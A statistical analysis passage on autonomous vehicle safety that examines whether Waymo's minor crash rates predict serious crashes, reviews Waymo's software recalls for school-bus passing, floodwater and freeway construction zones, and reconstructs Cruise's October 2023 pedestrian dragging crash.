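Waymo stopped comparing its property-damage crashes with the human benchmark after federal reporting rules changed in June 2025, because no data on human drivers follow the new rules. The rest of this comparison must therefore treat injury and airbag crashes as "minor", although many people would not call them that.

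### Separating the new miles

Each release includes all the miles in the previous one. About 81% of the miles in the June 2026 figures were already in the March figures, so the percentages would look stable even if Waymo's driving had changed a good deal in between. Seeing what happened in the new miles requires subtracting the earlier counts from the later ones.

The earlier counts, like the June ones, are calculated from Waymo's percentages. Through March 2026, for example, Waymo reported 707 fewer injury crashes than the human benchmark, an 81.93% reduction. That implies about 863 crashes for the benchmark and 156 for Waymo. Waymo's total through June was 183, so about 27 of those crashes came after March.

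| | Through September 2025 | Added in the December release | Added in the March release | Added in the June release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miles (millions) | 127.2 | 43.6 | 49.9 | 50.7 |
| Injury crashes | 94 | 28 | 34 | 27 |
| Injury crashes per million miles | 0.74 | 0.64 | 0.68 | 0.53 |
| Airbag crashes | 39 | 9 | 18 | 14 |
| Airbag crashes per million miles | 0.31 | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.28 |
| Serious crashes | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

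(The March release added Atlanta for the first time, so its new miles include some that Waymo drove there earlier. Waymo also occasionally reclassifies an old crash, so the counts are approximate.)

In the latest 50.7 million miles, the injury rate was 25% lower than in all earlier miles. With only 27 crashes, a change at least that large in either direction would happen by chance about one time in five. The airbag rate was 8% lower, which could easily be chance.

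No serious crashes occurred in those miles, but at the earlier rate of 3 in 220.6 million miles, the expected number was only 0.69 and the chance of seeing none was 50%. If serious crashes had become rarer in exact proportion to injury crashes, the expected number would have been 0.52 and the chance of seeing none 60%. Seeing none was therefore almost as likely without a link between the two rates as with one. The serious crash rate could also have risen, since even a doubled rate would have left a 25% chance of seeing none.

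A longer comparison doesn't help much. Waymo drove 144 million miles after the September 2025 release with no new confirmed serious crash, and its injury rate was 16% lower than before. Both rates fell, which is consistent with the pyramid. But if the serious crash rate had never changed, there would still be about a 10% chance that all three serious crashes happened in the first 127.2 million miles. The drop in the injury rate could easily be chance too. Waymo may also still list a recent serious crash as "unknown".

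Waymo's reported reduction in serious crashes nevertheless kept growing, from 92% in March (Waymo, 2026) to 94% in June (Waymo, 2026) and 95% in September. The number of serious crashes stayed at three throughout. The percentage rose because the expected number of human crashes grew with the mileage, and it will keep rising until another serious crash happens. The rise strengthens the evidence that Waymo is safer than human drivers, but it isn't evidence that Waymo's driving improved during those months.

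The benchmark changes too much between releases to calculate a reduction for each quarter by also subtracting the expected human crashes. In Phoenix, Waymo added 11.6 million miles between March and June, but the expected number of serious crashes by human drivers stayed at about 9.5 because Waymo's estimate of the human rate fell. Subtraction would imply that human drivers would have about zero serious crashes over those 11.6 million miles.

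### Comparing cities

If injury and serious crash rates are linked, Waymo should also have more serious crashes per mile in the cities where it has more injury crashes per mile. Comparing cities is closer to ranking than to tracking a trend, but it uses one company's cars and one reporting system. The expected counts in the last column are based on the benchmark rates that Waymo gives for each city.

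| City | Miles (millions) | Waymo injury crashes per million miles | Benchmark | Reduction | Serious crashes: Waymo / expected for human drivers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 92.1 | 0.56 | 1.95 | 71% | 1 / 9.5 |
| San Francisco | 82.4 | 0.67 | 6.71 | 90% | 2 / 33 |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 0.86 | 2.49 | 65% | 0 / 10 |
| Austin | 21.1 | 0.52 | 3.25 | 84% | 0 / 3.6 |
| Atlanta | 8.6 | 0.81 | 6.44 | 87% | 0 / 1.9 |

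Los Angeles looks like a counterexample to the pyramid. Waymo has its highest injury rate and smallest injury reduction there, but no serious crashes. In San Francisco, it has its largest injury reduction but two of the three serious crashes.

This is very weak evidence against a link. If Waymo's serious crash rate were the same everywhere, the expected number of serious crashes in Los Angeles would be only 0.74, with a 48% chance of none. The difference between 65% and 90% also comes more from the human benchmark than from Waymo's own injury rate. Waymo's rate is 28% higher in Los Angeles than in San Francisco, while the human benchmark is 2.7 times as high in San Francisco as in Los Angeles.

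Among human drivers in these five cities, injury crashes and serious crashes do move together. Both rates rise in the same order, from Phoenix to Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and San Francisco. Two unrelated rankings of five cities would match by chance 1 time in 120. Dense traffic and large numbers of pedestrians could cause both kinds of crash, although differences in how police record injuries could also affect both rates. Waymo's injury rates follow a different order, with Los Angeles highest and Austin lowest. The conditions that make a city dangerous for human drivers may therefore not be the ones that make it difficult for Waymo, so the human pattern might not apply to Waymo.

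The cities' ranking by crash reduction depends on which crashes researchers count. San Francisco has the largest reduction of the five cities in Waymo's injury data, but not in the independent study by Teoh and colleagues, which included property-damage crashes serious enough to report to the police. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) gives that study's results by city. Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower than human drivers' in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles and 35% lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was 4% higher, based on few crashes.

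Differences in how police record crashes probably explain part of the reversal. In the benchmarks that Kusano and colleagues used, injury crashes made up 68% of police-reported crashes in San Francisco, 45% in Los Angeles and 29% in Phoenix. San Francisco's police apparently record relatively few crashes in which nobody is hurt, so comparisons of all crashes make human drivers there look safer than they are and Waymo's advantage look smaller.

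Carol Flannagan, a research professor at the transport research institute UMTRI, said in Waymo's June statement that the consistency of the results across locations supports the company's conclusions. It does support the conclusion that Waymo has fewer injury crashes than human drivers. But the five cities had only three serious crashes between them, which is too few to show whether Waymo's minor and serious crash rates move together.

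### How many miles it would take

To detect a doubling of Waymo's serious crash rate, its cars would have to drive far enough to expect about 9 serious crashes at the old rate, and so about 18 at the doubled rate. This assumes that serious crashes happen independently at a steady rate. It also assumes a common standard for the test, which is to give a false alarm no more than 5% of the time and detect a real doubling 80% of the time.

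The requirements below are based on Waymo's average rates through June 2026 and on 4 million miles a week, which Waymo says it now exceeds.

| Type of crash | Waymo's count in 271.3 million miles | Miles needed to detect a doubling | Time at 4 million miles a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 183 | 13 million | 3 weeks |
| Airbag fired in any vehicle | 80 | 31 million | 8 weeks |
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 810 million | 4 years |

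A company could notice a doubling of its injury crashes within a month, but it would need years to notice the same change in serious crashes. By then it would have replaced its software many times.

The 810 million miles is an uncertain estimate. The interval around Waymo's three serious crashes runs from 0.62 to 8.8, so the required distance could be anywhere from 280 million to 3.9 billion miles. The estimate also assumes that the old rate is known. If researchers had to estimate that rate from data too, they would need about 18 serious crashes before the change and 36 after it, or roughly 1.6 billion miles in each period.

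Detecting one doubling of the serious crash rate wouldn't establish a link. Researchers would also have to see the injury rate change, preferably several times and in both directions, and check whether the serious rate followed. Waymo's injury rate has been fairly stable since 2025, so there have been few changes to test.

### Insurance claims

Swiss Re and Waymo compared insurance claims that other people made for damage or injury with those involving human drivers. Waymo reports the results of two studies:

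| Miles | Comparison group | Property-damage claims | Bodily-injury claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.8 million | Human drivers overall | −76% | −100% |
| 25 million | Human drivers overall | −88% | −92% |
| 25 million | Drivers of cars from model years 2018 to 2021 | −86% | −90% |

In the larger study, property-damage claims and injury claims fell by similar percentages. This is perhaps the most encouraging result for using minor crashes as a guide to serious ones. The study also covers less severe crashes than Waymo's injury data, because property-damage claims include collisions in which nobody was hurt.

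Still, bodily-injury claims are often for injuries such as a sore neck, so the study compares damage with mostly modest injuries. One collision can also lead to both kinds of claim, which would make the two rates similar even if minor and serious crash rates were otherwise unrelated. And between the smaller study and the larger one, the reduction in damage claims grew while the reduction in injury claims shrank. If the two rates were closely linked, the reductions should have changed in the same direction, though the difference is probably due to chance in the smaller study.

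### Why equal reductions don't make a forecast

The larger problem is that a comparison with human drivers doesn't measure whether minor and serious crash rates move together over time. Suppose human drivers would have 1,000 minor crashes and 100 serious ones over a certain distance, and a robotaxi fleet has 100 and 10. Both are 90% lower. The company then releases an update that makes the cars park more carefully but cross intersections faster. Over the same distance after the update, the fleet has 80 minor crashes and 20 serious ones.

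Minor crashes have fallen by a fifth, while serious crashes have doubled. The fleet's rates are still lower than those of human drivers, by 92% for minor crashes and 80% for serious ones. A manager who had taken the earlier, equal reductions as proof that the two rates move together would have wrongly inferred from the fall in minor crashes that serious crashes had fallen too.

The reasons Waymo has lower crash rates than human drivers may also differ from the reasons its rates change over time. Waymo says its cars are designed to reduce or eliminate the main causes of fatal crashes, such as speeding and impaired or distracted driving. Sober, attentive driving should reduce both minor and serious crashes relative to humans. But no version of the software gets drunk or distracted, so this advantage can't explain why crash rates are worse in one quarter than another. Those changes are more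 likely to come from new software, new streets or a different mix of trips, which could affect minor and serious crashes quite differently.

Kusano and colleagues warned in 2023 that the effect of automated driving might differ by crash severity. Waymo's current figures are consistent with that warning, since the reduction is larger for serious crashes than for injury crashes.

### Disputes over the benchmark

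Critics have also questioned whether Waymo compares itself fairly with human drivers. CleanTechnica's *Waymo Shares Stunning Safety Update* (2026) suggests the results might look less impressive if Waymo compared itself only with new cars that have modern driver assistance. Waymo replies that it wants to measure its effect on roads as they are, including old cars and drunk drivers. It says it can't calculate a local crash rate for sober drivers or for taxis because nobody publishes their mileage in enough detail.

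The Swiss Re results weaken the objection, since Waymo's advantage was only two percentage points smaller against the newer cars. But those cars were from 2018 to 2021, and new cars on sale in 2026 may do better.

Quartz (2026) reports analysts' concerns that Waymo drives only on urban roads it has already mapped and that it has had few severe crashes. It also reports calls for more independent evaluation. Waymo responds to the concern about road type by saying that its benchmark also excludes freeways, uses crashes from the same counties and gives more weight to the areas where its cars drive most. It plans to report freeway results separately once its cars have driven enough freeway miles. The benchmark doesn't adjust for time of day, although human crash rates are generally higher late at night.

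These choices change the size of Waymo's advantage in injury crashes but don't erase it. Without the correction for crashes that human drivers don't report, the 82% reduction would be about 74%. Removing the weighting by area as well would lower it to about 66%, assuming the weighting still has the effect that Waymo measured in 2024. IIHS found that Waymo had 81% fewer injury crashes than human drivers, almost the same as Waymo's own figure, but its analysis wasn't fully independent because it used crash reports and mileage that Waymo supplied.

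The lack of separate results on deaths is harder to make up for. Waymo has published a human benchmark for fatal crashes, but for now it includes deaths in the serious category. It reasons, rightly, that leaving them out would make a system whose worst crashes were nearly all fatal look safer than it was. But combining the two also means that the main figures wouldn't show a change in the share of serious crashes that kill someone.

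Some harm never enters the crash data. A Verge story reposted by thevergetoday.pages.dev (2026) describes a driverless Waymo that blocked an ambulance for about two minutes during a mass shooting in Austin in March 2026. The car didn't hit anything, so the delay didn't count as a crash of any severity.

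## Waymo's software recalls after minor events

Like the car that blocked the ambulance in Austin, most of the cars whose behavior led to Waymo's recent software recalls didn't hit anything. In a software recall, a company notifies NHTSA that its vehicles have a safety defect and fixes it with a software update instead of a garage repair.

The recalls are better evidence about precursors than Waymo's crash rates are, because each one connects small events to a particular fault. Waymo's filings give these dates and counts for the six recalls from February 2024 to June 2026:

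| Recall filed | What the cars did | Vehicles | Known events | First event | Fix or limits began | Recall decided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feb 2024 | Hit a towed pickup | 444 | 2 | Dec 11, 2023 | Dec 20, 2023 | Feb 7, 2024 |
| June 2024 | Hit a utility pole | 672 | 1 | May 21, 2024 | May 21, 2024 (map), May 29 (software) | June 5, 2024 |
| May 2025 | Hit gates and chains | 1,212 | 16 | Dec 4, 2022 | Nov 7, 2024 (last of several updates) | May 1, 2025 |
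| Dec 2025 | Passed stopped school buses | 3,067 | At least 13 | Sept 22, 2025 | Nov 5, 2025 | Dec 2, 2025 |
| May 2026 | Drove into floodwater | 3,791 | 1 | Apr 20, 2026 | Apr 20, 2026 (limits only) | Apr 24, 2026 |
| June 2026 | Entered freeway construction zones | 3,871 | 13 | Apr 11, 2026 | Late April 2026 (limits), June 16 (software) | June 8, 2026 |

None of the six filings records an injury, so Waymo's published injury and airbag rates would not have revealed these faults.

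### From event to recall

Waymo may learn of an event from its own monitoring, a traffic citation or a complaint. Its Field Safety Committee oversees the analysis and can keep the cars off certain roads or release an update ahead of schedule. The company's Safety Board decides whether to file a recall. NHTSA then acknowledges and publishes any recall filing.

Waymo often fixes the software before it files a recall. In the first four cases, it had updated every affected car before its Safety Board decided to file, so those recalls were mostly public records of completed repairs.

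NHTSA follows up on recalls. After the pole recall, Ansley, the head of the agency's recall management division, reminded Waymo that a manufacturer must send eight quarterly status reports. After the flood recall, NHTSA demanded an amended filing because Waymo had described only temporary limits and no final remedy. If the agency doubts that a fix worked, it can investigate the remedy by opening a recall query.

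The number of vehicles in a recall is a poor measure of the danger. Waymo's cars largely share the same software, so a fault in one usually affects them all, and the number recalled mostly reflects the size of the fleet. For example, Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles after an incident involving one empty car in floodwater.

NHTSA's form has a box for the cause of the defect, which Waymo left blank or marked "not reported" in all six filings. Elsewhere in the filings, Waymo gives its own account of some of what went wrong.

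### Hitting a pickup, a pole and gates

In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024), Waymo described how two of its cars hit the same pickup in Phoenix on December 11, 2023. A tow truck was pulling the pickup backward, at an angle that left it sticking out into the next lane. The first Waymo came up behind in that lane, and its front left corner hit the pickup. The tow truck drove on, and the second Waymo hit the pickup several minutes later.

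In a statement published by ADAS & Autonomous Vehicle International, Waymo said its software predicted the pickup's motion incorrectly because the two vehicles were pointing in different directions. The software may have predicted that the pickup would go roughly where it was pointing.

Both contacts were at low relative speed. If a Waymo had hit a pickup of equal weight at a relative speed of 30 mph, each vehicle's velocity would have changed by about 15 mph, and the Waymo's by more if the tow truck's weight had added to the pickup's. Such a crash could injure people, including anyone in the tow truck. But the fault could occur only when a vehicle was being towed at a persistent angle in the Waymo's path, which Waymo called exceptionally rare.

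Two Waymos misjudged a tow truck and made contact within minutes of each other. Every Waymo with that software was liable to make the same mistake, whereas one human driver's error doesn't carry over to the next driver. The second contact therefore added little evidence about how common the fault was, though it helped rule out a problem with one car.

The pole recall followed a single collision. An empty Waymo heading to a pickup in Phoenix hit a wooden utility pole at 8 mph while pulling over in an alley, according to *Waymo updates software after robotaxi drives into telephone pole* (Wessling, 2024). The poles in the alley were level with the road, without a curb.

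In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024), Waymo listed four conditions for the fault. The pole had to be within the road with no hard edge marked on the map, it had to be in the car's intended path, there had to be nothing else nearby that the car would avoid, and the software had to give the pole a low "damage score". Waymo doesn't define the term there, but the score presumably estimates how much harm hitting an object would do, so that a car doesn't swerve for a plastic bag.

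A car at 25 mph has almost ten times the kinetic energy of one at 8 mph, and a utility pole absorbs little of it. Mistaking a pole for something harmless on a faster road could therefore injure a passenger, but most such roads have curbs or mapped edges that would have kept the car away from the pole. Giving a person a low damage score would be much worse. Waymo described the defect as limited to poles and similar permanent objects, and there is no sign that the software made the same mistake with people.

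The gates and chains took much longer to fix. NHTSA opened an investigation in May 2024 and cited seven collisions with these barriers since December 2022. Waymo later told the agency about nine more. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025), Waymo had already identified the barriers as a weakness and was working on updates when the investigation began. The release it eventually named as the remedy came 23 months after the first collision NHTSA cited.

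Waymo attributed the collisions to how its software detected or responded to the barriers, an explanation that would fit almost any collision with an object. At higher speed, a car could tear a gate loose and throw it at a bystander, or a chain could come up over the hood. A barrier may also be there to keep cars away from people or a drop. None of the 16 collisions injured anyone, which may be one reason the problem lasted so long.

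Federal rules still require reports of collisions like these, so a regulator could have found all three faults by reading them.

A recall from November 2026 also followed a collision. A Waymo obeyed an officer directing traffic at an intersection, but something then briefly blocked the officer from view, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). The car may have stopped following the signal when it lost sight of the officer. If so, the same failure could send a car into cross traffic or toward firefighters on foot. Waymo finished the update on November 6, about two weeks before it filed the recall.

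### School buses, floodwater and closed freeways

The school-bus fault began with a software release dated August 20, 2025, which changed how Waymo's cars predicted what other road users intended to do. The cars had long had features to keep them out of the way of public buses and school buses. After the update, a Waymo that had stopped for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was in the bus's way, and drove on to clear the road while children were still getting on or off. Waymo gave this explanation in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025).

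NHTSA described a case in Atlanta in which a Waymo stopped, then drove around the front of a school bus, close to students getting off, and down the other side past the extended stop arm. In Austin, a Waymo pulled away while a student was crossing the street, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026).

Waymo's engineers found the cause in October while investigating a rise in the rate of these violations. A rate of minor events was therefore useful here, but it covered only one narrow kind of event, in one fleet, soon after a software release. Waymo's overall collision rate would not have helped because none of the cars hit anything.

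Waymo argued that the cars could still detect and avoid people while passing a bus. That's a fair point, since hitting a child would have taken a second failure or very bad luck. But good sensors and quick braking can't always keep a car from hitting a child who runs out from behind a large vehicle. On January 23, 2026, a Waymo struck a child who ran out from behind a double-parked SUV near a school in Santa Monica, and the child had minor injuries, according to NHTSA. Motor1's *Waymo Is Facing A Major Recall Because They Might Enter Freeway Construction* reported Waymo's statement that the car had slowed from 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact. NHTSA's account mentions no school bus, so the bus violations don't seem to have foreshadowed this crash.

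The flood recall involved a faulty decision by the software after it had detected the hazard. On April 20, 2026, an empty Waymo in San Antonio reached a flooded stretch of a road with a 40 mph limit. The software detected water that might be too deep, and the car slowed but kept going, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). It got stuck, and with deeper or faster water and a passenger aboard, the same decision could have drowned someone. That day, Waymo stopped its cars from driving where and when such floods were likely. It was still working on a permanent fix when Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Robotaxis After Vehicle Drove on a Flooded Road* (2026) appeared in May.

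The 13 events in the freeway recall happened on only three days. One car in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs into a construction zone on April 11, and five more did so on April 19. On May 18, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into closed lanes. Workers on foot in such zones have little protection from a car at freeway speed. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo said its software had failed to recognize the construction zones, had given too much weight to avoiding other freeway hazards, or both.

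The recalls without collisions arguably involved more danger than the ones with them. A reviewer ranking events by their potential for serious injury or fatality (SIF) would put an empty car passing a school bus well above an empty car hitting a pole at 8 mph, even though only the second caused damage. But the federal reporting order covers only crashes, so a company has to report hitting the pole but not passing the bus or entering a construction zone.

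### The crash that a good fix prevents

Even if every one of these fixes had worked, the record would look the same whether the recalls had prevented serious crashes or no serious crashes had been coming. To prove that a minor event was a precursor to a serious crash, someone would have to leave the fault in place and wait for it to hurt somebody, which no responsible company would do.

Even an unfixed fault might not settle the matter for years. Suppose Waymo's cars meet a pickup towed at an awkward angle once every 8 million miles, and one encounter in 50 would seriously hurt someone if the software stayed the same. (I.e., one serious crash every 400 million miles. The numbers are invented, but Waymo had driven only about 7 million rider-only miles by October 2023, so the first isn't outlandish.)

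Over the roughly 260 million miles that Waymo drove from then until June 2026, its cars would have met about 32 such pickups. Without a fix, the expected number of serious crashes would be only 0.65, with a 52% chance of none. A perfect fix would also have produced none, so serious crashes alone would give almost no way to tell whether the fault had been fixed.

The minor contacts would be much more informative, because if most of the 32 encounters had ended in a scrape, Waymo would have known within months that its fix had failed. Like simulations, minor contacts can therefore test a repair even when they can't prove what it prevented.

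None of Waymo's later recalls involved towed vehicles, poles or gates, which is mild evidence that the fixes for those problems worked. Waymo claimed only that its update "significantly reduced the likelihood" of hitting gates and chains.

The same problem makes it hard to correct for hindsight in cases like Uber's. People who study only famous crashes will find plenty of precursors, but they won't learn how many similar faults companies caught in time or how many would never have hurt anyone.

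### Fixes that didn't hold

Waymo finished updating its cars on November 17, 2025, and said it believed they now handled school buses better than human drivers. But the Austin school district reported five more incidents that month after Waymo said it had made the updates, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). The district had documented 19 violations in total and wanted Waymo to stop driving while students traveled to and from school. On November 24, NHTSA official Topka asked in *School Bus Follow Up Austin* (2025) whether Waymo had done so and whether it had a suitable fix.

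On November 6, 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles because most of the school bus incidents it had identified happened after the update. The blog Bot Mutiny reports in *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) that the total number of incidents isn't public, and that Waymo says it has received no citations since March.

The fix may have reduced the rate of violations even though most incidents came after it, because Waymo drove many more miles in the later period. Judging by its published mileage, Waymo drove roughly 30 million miles between the wide release of the faulty software in mid-September 2025 and November 17, and about another 120 million by the end of June 2026. If its cars had 10 violations in the first period and 15 in the second, 60% would have come after the fix, yet the rate per mile would have fallen by more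 than 60%. The true numbers could be better or worse than that.

The lack of citations is also weaker evidence than it sounds, because schools are closed for much of the summer and the first violation Waymo knows of didn't lead to a citation.

One incident after the update had a different cause from the one Waymo had fixed. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account. On the morning of January 12, 2026, an empty Waymo in Austin stopped for an oncoming school bus. It sent a remote assistant in Michigan a query about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms.

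Waymo's update had addressed the software's tendency to get out of a bus's way. It couldn't have prevented a person from giving the wrong answer, though better software might not have needed a person's help. Five human drivers also passed the bus, which suggests that Waymo's comparison with humans could be correct. But doing better than human drivers is a weak standard here, and any car that doesn't stop endangers a child crossing the road.

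Waymo's measures failed twice on freeways. After the Phoenix events in April, it restricted freeway driving until it had improved how its cars handled closures. In May, its Bay Area cars still entered closed lanes, this time by driving between cones. Waymo restricted freeway driving again, updated the software and began resuming freeway trips on June 25.

Waymo vehicles had eight more closed-lane incidents between October 1 and November 6, and three more on November 9, according to Rivers (2026) in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*. On November 10, a Waymo briefly drove onto the shoulder while trying to pass police who were slowing traffic. The California DMV barred Waymo from the state's freeways on November 11, citing "recurring incursions" despite corrective measures, according to Paoletto (2026) in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*.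 Waymo then stopped freeway driving in every city. On November 19, it filed a new recall covering 4,488 vehicles but did not yet have a remedy.

In both these events and the earlier collisions with gates and chains, cars went through barriers meant to keep them out. Described that broadly, collisions in 2022 foreshadowed the freeway incidents of 2026, but almost any two failures look related if the description is broad enough, as with the Pennsylvania accidents that Manuele cites. Waymo's account of the May events also includes cars giving too much weight to other freeway hazards, which has no obvious connection to a chain across a driveway.

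A failed fix provides evidence that a successful one can't. If the same kind of event keeps happening after a fix, the company either misunderstood the cause or missed other causes. The hazard also remains on the road, so each new event provides more evidence about whether such events injure people.

There have been too few incidents so far to learn much from the lack of injuries. Waymo reported no collisions in the 11 closed-lane incidents of October and November. If one such incident in 10 led to a collision, there would still be a 31% chance of seeing none in 11. If one in four did, the chance would be about 4%. The record is therefore compatible with a risk of one in 10, which would be intolerable with road workers in the lane. These estimates also assume that the incidents were independent, although three happened on the same day and involved the same construction zone.

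The DMV judged the freeway incidents by the harm they could have caused, without waiting for better data. Nobody will find out whether another such incident would kill a worker while Waymo's cars stay off freeways.

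## Cruise's record before the October 2023 pedestrian dragging

It is unclear whether the faults behind Waymo's recalls would ever have seriously hurt anyone. At Cruise, a severe crash followed a series of smaller events, so it is possible to check which of them shared a cause with it. On October 2, 2023, a hit-and-run driver in San Francisco knocked a pedestrian into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The car ran over her, stopped, and then dragged her underneath it for about 20 feet. She survived with severe injuries.

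### The first 5 million miles

Cruise began driverless rides in San Francisco in September 2021 and compared its crash rate with that of human ride-hail drivers. Laing and Welch (2023) reported in *Federal regulators are investigating whether Cruise robotaxis are risky to pedestrians* that two weeks after the October 2023 dragging, Cruise still said its record over 5 million miles "continues to outperform comparable human drivers".

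How a robotaxi fleet's crash rate compares with that of human drivers depends heavily on the benchmark. Kusano and colleagues give two for San Francisco, one based mostly on ride-hail driving and the other on police-reported crashes. A fleet with 100 crashes in 5 million miles would have a crash rate 69% below the first and almost double the second.

Both comparisons mostly count minor collisions. By Waymo's benchmark for San Francisco, human drivers would average about two crashes with a serious injury or death in 5 million miles, with a 14% chance of none. Cruise's lack of a serious crash before October 2023 was therefore only mild evidence that its cars were safer than human drivers.

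Cruise had recalled its software twice before the October 2023 dragging. In June 2022, one of its cars was turning left across traffic when an oncoming driver approached at about 40 mph in a lane for buses and right turns. The software predicted that the driver would turn right, and the Cruise braked in the middle of the intersection. The driver went straight and hit it. Gizmodo reported that two people were injured. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2022) called this the only such incident in more than 123,560 driverless left turns across traffic.

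In March 2023, a Cruise car ran into the back of an articulated city bus. The rear section of the bus had blocked the car's view of the front section, and the software kept predicting that the front was moving ahead and pulling the rear along, although the bus was slowing down. Cruise said in its *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), filed that April, that it had introduced the fault in January and fixed it two days after the collision. Cruise's chief executive, Kyle Vogt, said its cars met buses like this every day and had never caused such a collision before, according to The Truth About Cars' *GM's Cruise Recalls 300 AVs After San Francisco Bus Crash*. The fault was only ten weeks old at the time of the crash, so most of those encounters happened before it existed and could not show whether it would cause a collision.

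NHTSA was also investigating whether Cruise's cars braked too hard. It opened that inquiry in December 2022 after three rear-end collisions, all with a test driver aboard. Cruise eventually found eight collisions that might be related, according to its *Equipment Recall Report* (2024), but argued that unexpected braking was less common in its cars than among human drivers.

City officials complained more about stalled cars. They repeatedly reported disabled Cruise cars blocking traffic and transit vehicles, according to *In a single night, self-driving startup Cruise went from sizzling startup to* (Mathews, 2024). InsideEVs lists an allegation that Cruise cars blocked responders to a shooting.

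*Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, by Carnegie Mellon University safety engineer Koopman (2024), describes an August 2023 collision between a Cruise car and a fire truck in which the Cruise's passenger was hurt. Cruise took half its robotaxis off the roads at the California DMV's request, according to Insurance Journal's *NHTSA Probes Pedestrian Risks at GM's Self-Driving Unit Cruise* (2023). The pedestrian crash came about six weeks later. Halving a fleet should roughly halve its crashes per week but leaves the risk per mile unchanged.

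Regulators were already worried about Cruise before the October 2023 dragging, and in 2017 its test cars had crashed far more often per mile than Waymo's. The dragging fits that ranking. Waymo had three serious crashes in 271.3 million miles, and Cruise had at least one in about 5 million. If both fleets had the same rate of serious crashes per mile, the chance that at least one of the four involved a Cruise would have been only 7%. This suggests that Cruise's cars were more dangerous, but people make the comparison because the crash happened, and Waymo drove most of its miles later, with newer software.

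### How the crash happened

Cruise hired the engineering firm Exponent to find the technical causes of the crash, and Cruise (2024) released Exponent's analysis together with a law firm's report on how the company had dealt with regulators. Cruise redacted much of Exponent's analysis. The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith, in *On Cruise's Crash (and Quinn's Report)*, criticizes the redactions and notes that Exponent is known for working with defendants. Koopman used both documents to reconstruct the sequence of events.

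The Cruise and a Nissan were waiting side by side at a red light. When it turned green, both drove toward a crosswalk on the far side of the intersection.

| Seconds from the Cruise's impact | Cruise's speed | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| −7.9 | 5.5 mph | The pedestrian enters the far crosswalk against a "Do Not Walk" signal |
| −5.3 | 13.5 mph | She leaves the Cruise's lane and enters the Nissan's |
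| −4.7 | About 15 mph | She stops in front of the Nissan, with oncoming traffic ahead of her |
| −2.9 | 17.6 mph | The Nissan hits her at 21.7 mph without braking |
| −2.0 | About 18 mph | The Cruise's software starts to lose track of her |
| −0.78 | 18.4 mph | She lands in the Cruise's lane, when the car is 21.5 feet from where it will hit her |
| −0.25 | 19.1 mph | The software starts to brake and steer right |
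| 0 | 18.6 mph | The front bumper hits her, and the left front wheel then runs over her |
| 1.78 | 0 | The car stops |
| 1.83 | Rising to 7.7 mph | The car starts to pull over, dragging her |
| 8.8 | 0 | The car stops for good, about 20 feet farther on |

Cruise's software based its response to a collision partly on where the car had been hit. It inferred this from the position it had recorded for the other object just before impact. But the pedestrian was so low and so close that the lidar (laser sensors) could detect only her raised leg, which was bent toward the next lane. The software therefore placed her beside the car and recorded a side impact. It then looked for a place to pull over in the outermost lane, instead of making the emergency stop it would have made after a frontal impact with a person.

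The car was already in the outermost lane, but because of an error in its map, the software didn't accept this as a place to stop. The car could have continued for up to 100 feet. It stopped sooner only because one wheel was spinning against the pedestrian's leg, and the software treated the difference in wheel speeds as a malfunction.

Cruise's software, like Uber's, failed to classify the pedestrian consistently. It also misjudged where she was, and that error affected what the car did after impact. Exponent found that the inconsistent classification had no such effect, because the software treated anything it hit that wasn't a vehicle as a possible person.

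Exponent and Koopman disagree about how avoidable the first impact was. Exponent says a reasonable human driver probably couldn't have avoided it, and the Cruise might not have either, even if it had reacted when the Nissan hit the pedestrian. But Exponent also calculates that braking 0.78 seconds before impact would have prevented contact. The Nissan hit her 2.1 seconds before that. By Exponent's figures, a person needs 2 to 3 seconds to respond to an unexpected hazard at night, but a computer that recognized the danger should need much less. Koopman's criticism therefore seems right, although he also notes that if the car had not reacted to anything earlier, it would have had to brake the instant she landed.

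### Caution around pedestrians

NHTSA opened PE23-018, its inquiry into Cruise's behavior around pedestrians, on October 16, two weeks after the crash. The opening document, NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2023), cites four incidents, including the crash itself. According to Insurance Journal (2023), the others were a contact in August and two incidents in videos posted online, in which the cars appeared not to yield to pedestrians in crosswalks.

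In the August incident, a Cruise car had started moving at a green light when a pedestrian stepped into the crosswalk. The car tried to swerve and stop but hit the pedestrian at 1.4 mph. The pedestrian went to the hospital complaining of knee pain.

That contact looks like a plausible precursor of the first impact in October, when a Cruise was again setting off from a green light as someone entered a crosswalk. The car more than doubled its speed during the 2.6 seconds that the pedestrian was in its lane, because the software predicted she would be gone before it arrived. Koopman argues that this may have broken California's rule on approaching pedestrians in crosswalks. If the car had held its speed at 5.5 mph until she left its lane, it would by then have been about 15 feet farther back and going 8 mph slower. That would probably have prevented the later impact or made it much lighter.

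Still, the resemblance may be superficial, because the software in August may have responded as quickly as it could to someone who stepped out late. An engineer would need to replay the August event to find out whether the software had wrongly predicted that the pedestrian would be out of the way.

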